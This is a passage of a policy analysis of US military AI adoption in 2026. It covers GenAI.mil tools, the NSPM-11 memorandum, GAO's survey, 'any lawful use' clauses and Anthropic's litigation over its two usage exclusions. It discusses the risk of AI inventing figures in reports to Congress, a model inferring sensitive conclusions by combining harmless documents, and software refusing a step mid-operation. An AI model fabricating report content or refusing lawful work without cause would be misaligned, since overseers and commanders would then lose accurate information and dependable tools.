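Some units have found good uses. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that works alongside soldiers and builds tools on GenAI.mil and other platforms. Its team at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, built an AI agent that cut one of the 101st Airborne Division's cyber tasks from 100 hours to 15. Another agent cut the time for a report on events at the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. This supports the argument that operators discover uses nobody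 in Washington would have listed. But by the time the team had built each agent, it also had a stated task, known users and an old process for comparison, so it could easily have checked how many errors the faster version made.

The Army's recruiters have a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star, which answers questions such as which waiver an applicant needs. It draws on a set of approved documents, and the Army built it in less than three months, so giving a system a narrow use evidently doesn't have to take years.

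*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes a more worrying use. Officials were pleased to have GenAI.mil write documents that legislators rely on to oversee the Pentagon. If one of these reports contains an invented figure, a congressional committee may have no other source to check it against. West Midlands Police have already included a football match invented by AI in an official report.

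Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, told the same conference where the task force spoke that a model can create a security risk by combining harmless documents into a sensitive conclusion. In Lee's hypothetical example, a model given maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans could work out which units will be least ready to fight in the next 60 days, though no single document contains that assessment. The example shows why an operational design domain for GenAI.mil would have to cover the combinations of data a model may see, as well as the topics people may ask about.

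### The June presidential memorandum

On 5 June, President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told them to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". He also asked for more specification than Hegseth had: agencies must choose AI that is "optimized for their intended use", and must test and validate it. The memorandum defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Like the engineers' definition, this can be applied only to a stated task.

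Trump set deadlines for turning this into rules. By early September, Hegseth was to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and other officials were to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. By early October, agencies were to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. By then, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence were also to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could do more for safety than anything else in either memorandum, if they include ways for a unit to test a model on its own task. Outsiders may not be able to check whether they do, because Trump allowed for classified versions.

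The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect testers from unannounced updates, but the benefit is smaller if the Pentagon replaces each model within 30 days of the next one's release.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" that conflicts with these policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a lawyers' briefing, interprets this as directed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

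### Waivers without enough people to judge them

Specialists in government contracting object that the Barrier Removal Board lets officials bargain away oversight that used to be standard. The board should probably waive a rule that requires a six-month security review of a model another agency approved last week. But someone has to tell that rule apart from one that protects people, and retirements, buyouts and layoffs have been shrinking the Pentagon contracting staff who could do so. The critics also point out that contracting officers have no method for judging a vague criterion such as objectivity.

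*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) is more sympathetic to Hegseth. Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago, and that the Pentagon now needs to build the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but didn't add evaluators, lawyers or testing facilities to match. It also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating the priority projects and did not report their progress.

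Kane and Chaudhry's best argument is that haste can be self-defeating, because if nobody has worked out how a model fails, soldiers will learn from its failures not to trust it and will stop using it. That is persuasive for errors that soldiers can see. But the two also warn that people defer too readily to confident recommendations with precise coordinates. If so, soldiers would trust a model more than they should when they can't see its errors.

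Two of their other points are weaker. They cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, but it dates from April 2025 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also complain that Trump's memorandum left unclear which office was responsible for making sure AI is reliable. The memorandum does assign named officials to write test methods and a strategy for managing risk, but it doesn't specify who will run the tests on each system or provide money for them, so the complaint is still largely valid.

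### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects for its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. In 2021 it adopted six principles for "Responsible AI", which include testing and continuous monitoring, but these are guidance and not strictly binding.

Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

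Most of these are systems for specific jobs, such as recognising targets or processing surveillance, rather than general-purpose ones, although GAO's examples also include "agentic" AI, which may rest on a general-purpose model. The survey is therefore poor evidence about GenAI.mil. It is still somewhat discouraging, because a target recogniser has a defined job and is much easier to monitor than a chatbot with 2 million users. The ten officials were describing their own projects, some at an early stage, so their accounts can't show how common these gaps are across the other 368.

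Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that the office meant to help these teams had filled only three of its ten posts by February and did not expect to fill the rest. The Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. A council where units could share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they had difficulties during that time that the council might have helped with. Hegseth's orders can't fully explain these problems, since the council stopped meeting more than a year before he issued them. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

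### What "any lawful use" leaves open

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows. The clause doesn't ensure that the model is good enough for a particular task, and a lawful use can still be a mistake. The intelligence office, for example, breaks no law merely by choosing a translation model that misses half the threats spoken in one dialect.

The laws of war bear on a model's reliability because they require commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A commander who knowingly relied on a model that confused hospitals with barracks could violate them. But these laws don't specify an acceptable error rate, and a commander can only know that a model confuses the two if someone has tested it on that task. The legal duty therefore depends on a test that the "any lawful use" clause doesn't require.

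What counts as lawful can also change, so the supplier can't know at signing which uses it has agreed to. Some limits on military AI, such as Directive 3000.09, are the Pentagon's own policy. If the clause treats policy as law, the Pentagon can widen the permitted uses by rewriting its policy. If it doesn't, the contract permits uses that the Pentagon's own rules forbid.

The Pentagon could buy the right to use a model for any lawful purpose and still have each unit record the tasks it gives the model and the error rates it will accept. The contracting specialists complain that the clause shifts responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. That does little harm if the government then manages the risk, and a military knows its missions better than a software company does. But the public text of Hegseth's memorandum orders officials to put the clause in every contract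 and does not order anyone to record the uses.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic refused to accept the clause in full. Neither side disputed most of the facts in Judge Rita Lin's later *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these rules and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied entirely on the contract.

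In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

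Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon was relying heavily on Claude at about the same time. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used it through the Maven targeting system to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Anthropic's exclusions didn't cover this, because Maven proposes targets for people to assess. Even the supplier with the strictest published limits had therefore not ruled out one of the most dangerous uses, and its list of forbidden uses didn't specify how accurate the target list had to be.

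On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws' definitions differ.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a "supply chain risk" | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
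| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the government's measures | 8 April: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
| Judgment | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door, but later dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin noted that officials had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after declaring it a danger. She also held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

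ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. They accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the 2018 act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulating the product. Other developers train their models to refuse some requests too, so on this reading a defence secretary could at least try to apply the label to any of them.

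The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

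### Who decides what a model is for

The government argues that voters choose the people who direct the military, and nobody elected Anthropic. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that commanders face uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. That worry is reasonable, since a squadron would not want to learn mid-operation that its software would refuse the next step.

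Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions, but he argues that a maker may exclude uses its product can't safely serve, because the maker knows best how the product fails. Manufacturers routinely state limits on pumps and aircraft engines, and customers rarely see that as a challenge to their authority. Anthropic told the court that it had never tested Claude for either of the excluded uses. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

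This argument fits Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous warfare better than its other refusal. Anthropic thought Claude couldn't do this reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be, and evidence could settle that question. The Pentagon and Anthropic could have agreed on a test and a pass mark, and lifted the exclusion if Claude passed. Instead, they exchanged drafts of contract language by email for three months.

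Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which a test could measure. Its larger concern was that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address, and a perfectly accurate model would make that worse. Whether to allow such surveillance is a question for Congress, and Anthropic has no special expertise in it, but a company can still decline work it thinks is wrong.

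An elected government may also decide to accept a risk that the maker won't. If Hegseth had wanted to use Claude in autonomous weapons despite Anthropic's warning, the military's procedure for accepting risk would have required him or another official to estimate how often Claude would fail and sign for the result.

At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyers argued that the department had to be able to trust its supplier because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon is limited in how well it can evaluate them, Fortune (2026) reported. But the models from the suppliers that the Pentagon kept are just as opaque, and Hegseth wants each new one in use within 30 days.
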